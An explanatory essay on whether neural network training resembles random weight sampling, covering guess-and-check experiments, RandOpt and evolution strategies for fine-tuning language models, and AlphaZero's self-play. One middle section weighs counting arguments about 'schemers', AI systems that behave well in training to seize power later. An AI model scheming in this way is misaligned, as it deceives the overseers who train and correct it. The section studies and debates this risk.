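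For deep networks, the margins are evidence of which solutions gradient descent tends to find, but they don't fully explain its accuracy. Peleg and Hein also trained their narrowest network on 400 examples. It generalised much better than it had from a few examples, so good weights existed even in this small network. Gradient descent did not find them from the smaller training sets, so its bias toward good solutions has limits.

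### Does the advantage shrink with more data?

These experiments stopped at 32 examples because guessing beyond that took too much computation. Physicists have a similar problem when they count how many arrangements of a material have a given energy, since random sampling would almost never find the rare ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* adapts one of their solutions, the Wang-Landau algorithm.

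The algorithm moves randomly through weight space and keeps a running estimate of how much of that space has each combination of training and test accuracy. Each weight is either −1 or +1, and each step proposes flipping a few of them. The algorithm readily accepts moves to combinations estimated to be rare and often rejects moves to those estimated to be common. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true volumes. Researchers can then use them to calculate the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data, without finding such a network by chance. The method is for measurement rather than training because it uses the test answers throughout.

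The experiments used three architectures, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, to sort handwritten digits or pictures of clothing into ten classes. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 examples. The advantage of gradient descent over a typical network found by guessing generally shrank as the training set grew.

This helps reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who used a related method on larger training sets. They found that in many tasks the typical fitting network generalised about as well as one from carefully tuned gradient descent, or better. In one of their examples, this stopped being true once the network was wide enough. The evidence suggests that gradient descent's own bias towards some solutions matters most when data are scarce. But 600 examples is still very few, and networks with only two possible values per weight may not behave like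 ordinary ones.

### Very wide and very deep networks

Theory can cover sizes that experiments cannot. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) analyses matrix factorisation, a simplified problem that theorists often use in place of full neural networks. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices, one per layer, and the entries of these matrices are the learner's weights.

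The true table has a simple structure called low rank. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, the missing number must be 6. A learner without a preference for low rank has no reason to choose 6 over any other number.

According to the first theorem, the accuracy of guess and check on unmeasured parts of the table falls to chance as the width (the inner dimension of the matrices) grows while the table, the measurements and the number of layers stay fixed. The networks that fit the measurements then do no better on those parts than networks drawn without using any data. The theorem assumes that the weights are independent random numbers from a well-behaved distribution, scaled so that the product of the matrices stays at a reasonable size. It also covers networks with nonlinear functions between the layers.

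This is because each entry of the product is a sum with one term for every inner unit. When there are many independent terms, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so knowing the entries 1, 2 and 3 reveals nothing about the fourth. Gradient descent that starts from small weights instead tends towards low-rank tables, and can recover the true one if the measurements contain enough information. Alexander and colleagues describe this as the first case in which guessing is provably worse than gradient descent.

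The second theorem shows that as layers are added at a fixed width, the chance that a network fitting the measurements will generalise approaches 1. It needs stronger conditions: there are no nonlinear functions between the layers, the true table has rank one, a rescaling keeps the overall size of the product fixed, and the measurements are good enough to tell different low-rank tables apart.

This happens because a random matrix stretches some directions more than others. After many multiplications, the most stretched direction dominates, and the product is almost exactly rank one. Nearly all deep random networks therefore have the same structure as the true table, and the measurements are needed only to identify the right one. In the small example, almost every deep network that produces 1, 2 and 3 will give a fourth number close to 6.

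### Small networks inside large ones

Other theorists have asked how much data guess and check needs when a simple explanation exists. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) studied networks whose weights can take only a limited set of values. They proved that random networks that fit the data generalise well if a much narrower network could have produced the same data. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended this result to deep networks with continuous weights.

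Their result depends on how many ways a small network can fit inside a large one. Suppose the small network has layers of 5 units and the large one has layers of 100. Five units in each large layer can copy the small network while the other 95 output zero. A ReLU unit outputs zero if its added constant is strongly negative and its incoming signals are weak.

Two successive layers of the large network have 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights between them. Of these, 9,500 lead out of silent units, so they only multiply zeros and can take any value without affecting the answer. Of the remaining 500, 25 have to stay close to the small network's weights, and 475 have to stay close to zero so that the silent units remain silent. Near-copies of a single small network therefore fill an enormous volume of the large network's weight space.

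Bad networks lose volume as the data accumulate. A network that is wrong on a share t of new cases fits n independent examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, or about e^(−tn). On average, fitting networks with an error of t or more thus take up at most about e^(−tn) of the weight space. The near-copies take up at least about q^(−wWD), where wWD is roughly the number of constrained weights and q reflects how precisely they must be set. The near-copies dominate once tn is well above wWD × log q. In general, log q grows in proportion to the depth of the small network, which gives an error rate of about

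wdWD / n

Here w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are the width and depth of the large one, and n is the number of training examples. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. An error is an output that differs from the true value by more than a chosen tolerance.

The theorem requires correct labels, bounded inputs and weights, and a small network that matches the target to within half the tolerance on every possible input. The large network must be wider than the small one and at least as deep. The learner does not need to know the small network or its size, so the guarantee can be based on the smallest network that matches the target this closely.

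For example, if the small network has 2 layers of 5 units, the large one has 10 layers of 100 units, and the training set has a million examples, the formula gives 5 × 2 × 100 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.01, or 1 percent. Classical guarantees, which must cover every function the large network can compute, scale roughly as W²D²/n. That equals 1 here, which is too large to be informative.

However, the omitted terms can weaken the guarantee considerably. With weights no larger than 1, one input between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01, the full theorem replaces the factor d = 2 with about 50, which weakens the guarantee from 1 percent to 25 percent before multiplication by a further constant. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the error changes with network size than for predicting the error itself.

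Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, which the learner must still reproduce. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the error is guaranteed to be at most roughly W × ε, again ignoring smaller terms. For a network 100 units wide, this guarantee is useless once 1 percent of the labels are wrong.

Nobody could run this learner in practice, as Madhow and Wang acknowledge, because a random draw would almost never fit a large data set. The theorem describes what guessing would find given unlimited time. It shows that an architecture can create a strong bias toward simple explanations even when the training method doesn't, but it doesn't show that this bias is the main reason ordinary training works.

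### Do the results conflict?

The main findings about width and depth seem to contradict each other.

| Work | Setting | Guessing in wider networks | Guessing in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | About the same | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Tables of low rank, fixed measurements | Falls to chance | Becomes perfect for rank-one tables |
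| Madhow and Wang | A small network explains the data | Guaranteed error grows with width | Guaranteed error grows with depth |

The width theorem applies when the data stay fixed and the network grows without limit. Madhow and Wang's bound then soon exceeds 100 percent and becomes uninformative, so the two theorems are compatible. The bound is also uninformative for 32 examples and a network of ordinary size, so it cannot conflict with Peleg and Hein's experiments, in which gradient descent did better.

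Guessing stayed well above chance in the image experiments, even in the wider networks. This is probably because similar images produce similar signals in a random network of any width, so an answer for one image carries over to others like it. In the matrix problem, different rows and columns have nothing in common at the start, and very wide random networks therefore treat them as unrelated.

The results on depth differ because the networks were fitted to different targets. Depth makes a random product of matrices closer to a rank-one table, which helps when the true table has rank one and would hurt otherwise. For image classifiers with ReLU units, extra layers made a random network less likely to fit the few training examples, and the networks that did fit performed worse on new examples.

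The broader idea that architecture contributes much of a network's ability to generalise has survived, but the original claim that guessing works as well as gradient descent on small image tasks has not, because it depended on running gradient descent from poor starting weights. After 16 examples, guessing got 82.8 percent of new digits right, while choosing evenly among all functions that fit those examples would have got 50 percent. Gradient descent from better starting weights removed most of the remaining errors.

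### Forecasting an AI system's goals by counting weights

Whether training resembles random sampling also matters for predicting what advanced AI systems will do. If it does, the chance that training produces a system with a certain goal is a ratio of volumes:

P(goal) = volume of weights that score well and have the goal / volume of all weights that score well

One could then forecast goals, or a tendency to deceive, by estimating which kinds of system take up the most space.

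The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed an argument of this type in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "schemer" to mean a system that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A system with almost any long-term goal could have reason to do this, because behaving well in training would protect the goal from being changed. Far fewer goals would lead a system to value good behaviour in itself. There seem to be more possible schemers than honest systems that score equally well, so training might be more likely to produce a schemer.

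Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks cannot generalise, because far more functions memorise the training data and fail elsewhere than capture the underlying rule. But in the previous section's seven-input experiment, trained networks did much better than picking at random, with equal chance, from all the functions that fit the training data. The number of possible functions is therefore a poor guide to which one training will find, and the number of possible goals may be an equally poor guide to which goal it will produce.

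A defender of the argument can answer that one should count weight settings instead of goals. This is a better count, but the argument's conclusion no longer follows easily from it. No one has measured how much volume each kind of goal takes up in weight space, and a million different deceptive goals could together take up less than one honest goal if each deceptive goal required many more weights to have precise values. A system that schemes needs a goal, an understanding of its training and a plan that connects the two. These requirements could make schemers rarer in weight space, unless a capable system needs most of these things anyway.

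Measuring them would be very difficult. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around one trained network within which its behaviour hardly changes. They found smaller volumes around networks that had overfitted their data and so generalised badly, which supports a link between volume and generalisation. But the total volume of deceptive networks would include many separate regions that nobody has found. The estimates are also much less precise than a forecast would need. If the volume around a model is one in 10^360,000,000, an error of 0.1 percent in the exponent changes it by a factor of 10^360,000.

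Even exact volumes would let us predict the result of training only if training sampled fairly from them. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of this assumption, in which training draws each set of weights with its exact Bayesian probability, is probably false for real networks. Training would have to run for an unrealistically long time before its starting point stopped affecting the result, and ordinary gradient descent does not spread evenly within a region of good solutions. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance of ending up in a whole region is proportional to the region's volume. If so, we could still learn something about the likely result by comparing volumes.

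The experiments with small data sets are evidence against relying even on the weaker version. In them, a forecast based on volume would have predicted about 17 percent errors, while gradient descent made fewer than 4 percent. The gap seems to narrow with more data, but agreement on test accuracy would not be enough to forecast goals, because two systems can give the same answers on every test and still act differently in situations the tests didn't cover. The training method could also matter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, may lose part of the architecture's bias toward simple functions.

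None of this makes deception unlikely. If gradient descent has its own biases, they could favour schemers or work against them, and the experiments on digits and photographs do not show which. Developers also train language models in stages, and the later stages start from pretrained weights. For goals that form in those stages, the relevant volumes of weight space are near the pretrained model, where good solutions may be much easier to find by chance.

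## Random guesses around a pretrained language model

Guessing all the weights of a language model is hopeless, but the odds are much better for guesses close to weights that pretraining has already found. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola improved models with billions of weights by making a few thousand copies, adding random noise to each, and keeping the ones that scored best.

### How RandOpt works

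Gan and Isola's algorithm, RandOpt, needs a pretrained model and a small set of examples with known answers, usually 200, from the task the model should get better at.

1. Draw a random number for every weight from a bell curve centred on zero, multiply it by a small noise scale such as 0.001, and add it to the weight.
2. Have this noisy copy answer the 200 examples, and record its score.
3. Do the same 5,000 times, always starting from the original weights.
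4. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
5. For each new question, let all 50 copies answer and return the most common answer.

The weights of copy i are θᵢ = θ + σᵢεᵢ, where θ is the original weights, εᵢ is the noise and σᵢ is the noise scale. No guess depends on another's result, so they can all run at the same time. For a model with 7 billion weights, 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors.

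Unlike guess and check, RandOpt makes its guesses around pretrained weights and combines the best ones by vote. The gain from the best of many small random changes does not depend on the number of weights, so a few thousand guesses can be enough even for a very large model, but only if improvements are common near the pretrained weights.

### Solution density

Gan and Isola measure how common improvements are with what they call solution density:

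δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score on a task, ε is random noise of a fixed typical size, and m is the required improvement. If 30 of 500 noisy copies beat the original by at least 5 percentage points, the density for that margin is 6 percent.

The researchers made 500 randomly altered copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the share of copies that did at least as well as the original was 0 percent for the model with 0.5 billion weights and 64 percent for the one with 32 billion. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. On this task, the share rose from 8 percent for the smaller model to 60 percent for the larger.

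Some of this growth may occur only because noise disturbs larger models less, since a copy whose answers hardly change will often tie with the original. But the density of copies that beat the original by margins such as 5 points also grew with model size, and ties cannot explain that.

Gan and Isola also argue that the good copies are specialists. They ranked 500 copies on seven tasks and found that the rankings for different tasks became less related as the models grew. Specialists would produce unrelated rankings, but so would copies whose scores differ mainly by luck.

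### Guessing with and without pretraining

To find out what makes good solutions common, Gan and Isola trained a small network to predict the next value of a curve from the most recent ones, and extended the curve by feeding each prediction back in. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of the network and looked for ones that continued a particular straight line correctly.

Without pretraining, the noise had almost no visible effect on the predictions. Larger noise changed them, but none of the copies continued the line well. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the copies continued the same opening in many different ways, and the best five fitted the line closely. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so guessing could not improve it.

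Random guessing worked only when the network had learned several kinds of curve but had not settled on the right one. The noise produced variations on the shapes in the pretraining data, and scoring them identified the one that fitted. Gan and Isola do not know whether varied data also explains why good solutions are common around language models.

Language models showed the same dependence on pretraining. RandOpt scored near zero on Countdown at every model size when it started from untrained weights. It also did not improve GPT-2, an early model with 0.1 billion weights.

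### Scores at equal compute

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods for language models that use backpropagation to make the wording of rewarded answers more likely. Evolution strategies improve a model through repeated rounds of random noise. All the methods used the same amount of training compute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an openly documented model with 7 billion weights. The chemistry task is to sort reactions into ten classes.

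| Method | Answers per question | Countdown | GSM8K | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 64.8 | 82.9 | 27.2 |
| PPO | 1 | 69.0 | 88.4 | 40.2 |
| GRPO | 1 | 68.5 | 87.0 | 51.0 |
| Evolution strategies | 1 | 71.0 | 87.2 | 45.2 |
| RandOpt | 50 | 85.0 | 89.5 | 43.0 |
| Evolution strategies with voting | 50 | 75.6 | 90.2 | 46.3 |

RandOpt was far ahead on Countdown, slightly ahead of the single-answer methods on GSM8K, and behind GRPO on chemistry. It did worse with the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion weights, reaching 8.4 percent on Countdown while PPO and evolution strategies reached almost 15 percent.

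The comparison equalises the computation used for training but not for answering. RandOpt takes a vote over 50 answers to each question, while PPO and GRPO give one answer. When Gan and Isola let PPO and GRPO vote too, both rose to about 79 percent on Countdown. The search also requires a lot of computation. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* that testing 5,000 copies on 200 examples requires generating a million answers. Gan and Isola reduced the computation needed for answering by training one model on the answers of the 50 copies. With a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, this model scored 84.3 percent on GSM8K, compared with 87.1 for the vote and 79.8 for the original. However, this extra step uses gradient descent.

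Better formatting also accounts for a large part of the gain. Gan and Isola analysed the 3-billion-weight model's GSM8K answers with a strict checker, which rejects a correct number in the wrong place. RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points on questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points on questions it had got wrong. It lost 0.7 points on questions the original model had answered correctly. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

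### Is there anything special about the noisy copies?

Cendra and colleagues ran RandOpt themselves with 1,000 guesses and found the best single copies disappointing. On Countdown, the 3-billion-weight model scored 15.5 percent, its best noisy copy averaged 18.9 percent, and a vote of the top 20 copies scored 50.1 percent. On harder maths problems, the best copy of a 1.5-billion-weight model did slightly worse than the original, while the vote did much better.

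A vote among copies of a model can be right even when most of the copies are wrong. If 20 of 50 copies give the correct answer, 42, and the other 30 all give different wrong numbers, the vote returns 42. Voting therefore helps whenever the correct answers agree and the mistakes are scattered, whether or not any of the copies is an expert.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested whether the noise has to be in the weights. They reproduced the reported gains with Gan and Isola's code, then repeated the procedure without changing any weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every token in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues gave each "copy" of the model a fixed random bonus or penalty for every token, which might make one copy slightly more likely to write "so" instead of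 "then" in all its answers. They selected the best 50 copies and had them vote as before. As a simpler comparison, they had the original model answer each question 50 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and took a vote over all 50 answers. The table gives their results on Countdown in percent.

| Model | Original | Noise in weights | Noise in token scores | Repeated answers, no selection |
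|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.3 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

The two kinds of noise gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six. On Countdown, repeated answers from the two larger models, left unchanged, did about as well as either kind of noise. Selection helped the weaker models, whose answers are less reliable.

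Gan and Isola had also tested voting with the unchanged Olmo model, but they got only 66.8 percent on Countdown, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0 percent. Different sampling settings may explain the gap. As in the first guess-and-check experiments, much of random search's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

On the chemistry task, both kinds of noise brought every Qwen model to exactly 31.9 percent. A program that always named the most common class would get the same score, so this result isn't evidence of skill in chemistry.

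The selected copies were hardly better than random ones. On 200 new Countdown questions, the original Olmo model scored 67.7 percent, random noisy copies averaged 69.4 and selected copies 69.7. The best copy had beaten the original by 11 points on the examples used for selection, but it led by only 2.4 points on the test questions. Luck could produce such a drop. At an accuracy of 67 percent, a score on 200 questions has a chance error of about 3 points, and the luckiest of a few thousand independent scores would be 11 or 12 points too high. The copies all answer the same questions, so their scores are not independent, and luck probably inflates the best score by less than this.

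In *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the supposed specialists by averaging the best copy for one task with the best copy for another. The averaged model beat the original on both tasks in only 26.9 percent of trials. Carefully selecting and checking the pairs raised this to 53.1 percent. The failures could mean that each specialist harms the other's task, or that many of the original gains were luck.

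These results weaken the claim that experts surround a pretrained model, but not the claim that many random changes leave it as good or slightly better. They also suggest that the original model can already produce most of the correct answers, and that selection and voting help pick them out. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure in the surrounding weights, and they tested only language models with up to 7 billion weights.

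### Evolution strategies

RandOpt discards everything it learned from the losing copies. Evolution strategies use all the scores to move the model, and then guess again from the new position. One round works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the current model and add different random noise, σεₙ, to each.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation. The result, Zₙ, is positive for copies that did better than average and negative for the others.
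4. Move the model towards the noise of the better copies and away from that of the worse ones.

The update formula is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

where α sets the step size. Suppose a model has two weights and a round uses two copies. The noise is (1, −0.5) for the better copy, with Z = 1, and (−0.2, 1) for the worse one, with Z = −1. The sum is (1.2, −1.5), and dividing by 2 gives (0.6, −0.75). The first weight therefore goes up by 0.6α and the second goes down by 0.75α.

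The method needs no backpropagation, but with small noise its update points along the gradient on average. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves under mild conditions that the average update approaches the gradient as the number of weights d grows, provided the noise per weight shrinks faster than 1/√d. With larger noise, the average update follows the slope of the average score in the region around the current weights.

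A single update is a rough estimate of that average. For a smooth score and small noise, the cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is typically about √(N/d) when the number of copies, N, is much smaller than the number of weights, d. With 30 copies and 3 billion weights, that is 0.0001, so nearly all of each step is in directions unrelated to the task.

Even so, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 copies per round. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more for models with a few million weights or fewer. On Countdown, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model's score rose from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with 20.1 percent using PPO and 32.5 percent using the better of two GRPO settings.

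The size of this advantage is uncertain because the reinforcement learning scores vary between papers. With the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model, Qiu and colleagues got 14.4 percent from evolution strategies and no more than 0.5 percent from PPO or GRPO. With the same model and task, Gan and Isola got 14.9 percent from evolution strategies, 14.8 percent from PPO and 13.0 percent from GRPO.

Thirty copies may be enough because few directions in weight space matter. Gan and Isola cite Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that a small number of directions dominate the improvement in reward when a language model is fine-tuned. Random movement in the other directions then does little damage to the task score, though it may damage other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies moved the weights about a thousand times as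 far as GRPO in the same number of steps, and that the models gradually lost earlier skills. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes such losses to overfitting rather than to the size of the movement. In its experiments, models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings, even when the weights moved far.

### Pretraining without gradients

Sarkar and colleagues also tried evolution strategies on a model with no pretraining. Their variant, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix from two much thinner matrices, which makes training with large populations about a hundred times faster. They used it to train a small network, with six layers of 256 units, to predict text one character at a time. All the network's weights were 8-bit integers, which are hard to train with backpropagation.

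They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 copies and concluded that pretraining needs large populations. The best network had a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a transformer they trained with backpropagation. This shows that pretraining without gradients is possible on a small scale. It does not show that evolution strategies are the better way to pretrain, because the two networks also differed in design and number format.

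Fine-tuning billions of pretrained weights took 30 copies per round, while pretraining this far smaller network took up to a million. The tasks are too different for the ratio to mean much, but RandOpt's failure with untrained weights also suggests that pretraining makes the search easier. Blind search works near a pretrained language model because gradient descent has already moved the weights to a region where good solutions are common.

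### Pretrained weights as prior knowledge

Gan and Isola propose treating pretrained weights as the centre of a distribution over models. This distribution resembles the prior over functions that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured in untrained networks. The common functions in untrained networks are merely simple, whereas many of the common functions around a large pretrained model can solve school maths problems.

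This prior knowledge also explains why RandOpt seems to need little experience. It selects its copies with 200 examples, but pretraining had already used an enormous amount of text. Gan and Isola present RandOpt as a probe of pretrained models rather than a better training method, and conclude that "post-training becomes easy once you have a strong pretrained representation". The gains level off with more guesses and larger models. They think this may mean that further progress requires a more structured search farther from the starting weights.

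Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, give more direct evidence that the abilities are already there. They froze each pretrained model and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which they added unchanged to the model's internal signals for every question. Any difference between the answers to two questions therefore had to come from the frozen model. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, adding these numbers raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method whose changes can depend on the question, reached 74.5 percent with roughly a hundred times as many trained numbers.

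To test the limits of this result, the same researchers removed the question-dependent part of LoRA's changes. The remaining part preserved 92 percent of the gain on rules the models could already follow, such as repeating the last word of the input, but 74 percent on an arbitrary letter cipher and a made-up lookup table. The models had to learn the last two rules from the new examples because pretraining could not have taught them.

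## AlphaZero and learning "from scratch"

Unlike language models, which get their prior knowledge from human writing, AlphaZero learned without human examples. This game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind started from random weights, played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) against itself, and reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe this as learning "tabula rasa" (from a blank slate), with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules.

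AlphaZero combines two older ideas, Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks. Traditional chess programs looked ahead as far as they could and covered every move. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, samples some lines of play and skips others. Plaat (2020) recounts in *Learning to Play* that it worked much better in Go but did not beat world champions until DeepMind added neural networks. The resulting program, AlphaGo, learned partly from human games and beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games in 2017, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

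### The training loop

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for every possible move. The other is v, a forecast of the final result for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. With random weights, both are worthless. Training then repeats these steps:

1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, using p and v as guides.
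2. It records π, the share of simulations that began with each legal move, and picks its move at random in proportion to these shares.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that p comes closer to π, and v closer to z, for positions from recent games.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

The error that gradient descent reduces is

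(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + λ‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the forecast was. The second is a sum over all moves a, and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. The third penalises large weights.

The loop works because the network usually chooses better moves with search than without it. Training the network to imitate the search results makes it stronger, which then improves the next search.

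### Choosing between two moves

Each simulation follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated yet. The network evaluates it, and the result enters the average of every move along the path, with its sign reversed for the opponent's moves. At each position on the way, the search takes the move with the highest score, by a formula from the AlphaGo Zero paper:

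score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through move a, and N(a) is the number of those simulations. P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N is the total number of simulations for all moves in the position, and c sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula favours moves with a high network probability but few simulations.

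Suppose a chess player in check can either block the attack or move the king. After 100 simulations with c = 1, the scores might be as follows.

| Move | P | Simulations | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.8 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.8 × 10 / 91 = 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Move the king | 0.2 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.2 × 10 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.33 |

The search examines the king move next, although its average is lower so far. If the new position's value is 0.9, the king move's average rises to 0.22 and the search continues with it. If the value is −0.9, its average falls to 0.05, its score drops to 0.22, and the search goes back to the block.

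Suppose 500 of the 800 simulations go to the block and 300 to the king move. The search's shares are then 0.625 and 0.375, while the network's probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2. Training raises the network's probability for the king move, so the next search in a similar position will try it sooner.

### Two searches

AlphaZero searches over both moves and weights. The search over moves tries lines of play, using the exact rules to determine the position after each move, and changes no weights. The search over weights is ordinary gradient descent.

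Trial and error better describes the first, though even there the network guides nearly every trial. The randomness comes from sampling moves in proportion to π and adding some noise to the network's probabilities, so that the games vary. A game has three possible results, which give at most 1.6 bits of information, while the tree search produces a target for every legal move in every position. Much of the detailed guidance for the weights therefore comes from looking ahead with a perfect simulator of the game.

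### Results and costs

Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish and Elmo, the champion programs in chess and shogi, and against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Each match had 100 games, with one minute per move.

| Game | Wins, draws, losses | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28, 72, 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | 90, 2, 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
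| Go | 60, 0, 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

In tests during training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. Critics objected that the fixed time per move and Stockfish's small memory allowance put it at a disadvantage. DeepMind reported a longer match in *Science* in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

The training times are short only because DeepMind used so much hardware. It generated games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips and trained the network on 64 newer ones. During training, a chess move took about 0.04 seconds. If a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, playing the 44 million games one after another would take about four and a half years.

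A person who played ten games of chess every day for thirty years would play about 110,000, a generous estimate for a human master. AlphaZero played 400 times as many in training. It overtook Stockfish three sevenths of the way through, after about 19 million games, or more than 170 such human careers. In its matches, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, or nearly five million per move. That is far more than any person considers, though Stockfish examined almost 900 times as many.

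However, counting the games a chess master has played leaves out what the master learned from books, teachers and other people's games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between two players having had the same amount of practice and having had access to the same recorded knowledge. The AlphaGo Zero paper notes that humanity built up its knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years. Compared with that total, 21 million games of Go look less wasteful. The ratio of 400 to 1 arises partly because human players can learn from others' conclusions, and so need fewer games of their own.

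### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero rediscovered some of this inherited knowledge. Silver and colleagues found that during training it came to play each of the twelve most common human chess openings frequently.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside the network. They scored each concept in positions from 100,000 games in a human chess archive. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. For every layer of the network, and at many stages of training, they then tested whether a weighted sum of the layer's signals could predict each score in new positions.

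Researchers could predict many chess concepts more accurately from the network's internal signals than from the raw board, so the network had computed something relevant to those concepts. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. Its forecasts of a game's result at first depended mainly on material, the number and kinds of pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important only later. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. AlphaZero's openings did not simply retrace the history of human play.

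The method shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses this information to choose moves. The predictions were also incomplete, and a test that starts from a list of human concepts cannot measure how much AlphaZero knows that people don't. Still, these concepts cannot have come from human games, so a learner that has to predict who will win can apparently find many of them in chess itself, given enough games.

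### What the programmers supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that they gave AlphaZero.

| Knowledge | How AlphaZero uses it |
|---|---|
| The shape of the board | In chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares, one of which might mark the player's own knights. The output has 73 such grids, covering 4,672 possible moves. |
| The exact rules | The tree search uses them to find the position after each simulated move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. |
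| Special rules and piece movements | Some input grids show castling rights and repeated positions. The output grids reflect how the pieces move. |
| The typical number of legal moves | It sets the scale of the noise that makes the search try unusual moves. |
| The typical length of a game | Chess and shogi games that run too long end as draws. |

These items differ greatly in importance. When the team replaced the output grids for chess and shogi with a plain list of moves, AlphaZero reached almost the same final strength and trained only slightly more slowly. The exact rules matter far more. AlphaZero used them in nearly three trillion simulations during its chess training, with 800 simulations per move and 80 moves per game.

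The list covers only knowledge of particular games, so it leaves out design choices that apply to all three games. AlphaZero reused the search settings from AlphaGo Zero, whose developers had tuned them with an automated search. It also reused Monte Carlo tree search and a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every small patch of the board.

### Marcus's objection

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these choices make "tabula rasa" the wrong description. He writes a mind's abilities as a function of four things:

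cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, and a would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights after reward. AlphaZero's a includes tree search, and its r includes the tree, the board and the rules of the game. It learned none of these from experience. Marcus also points out that most of the researchers behind AlphaGo Zero knew Go well, and one was a former European champion.

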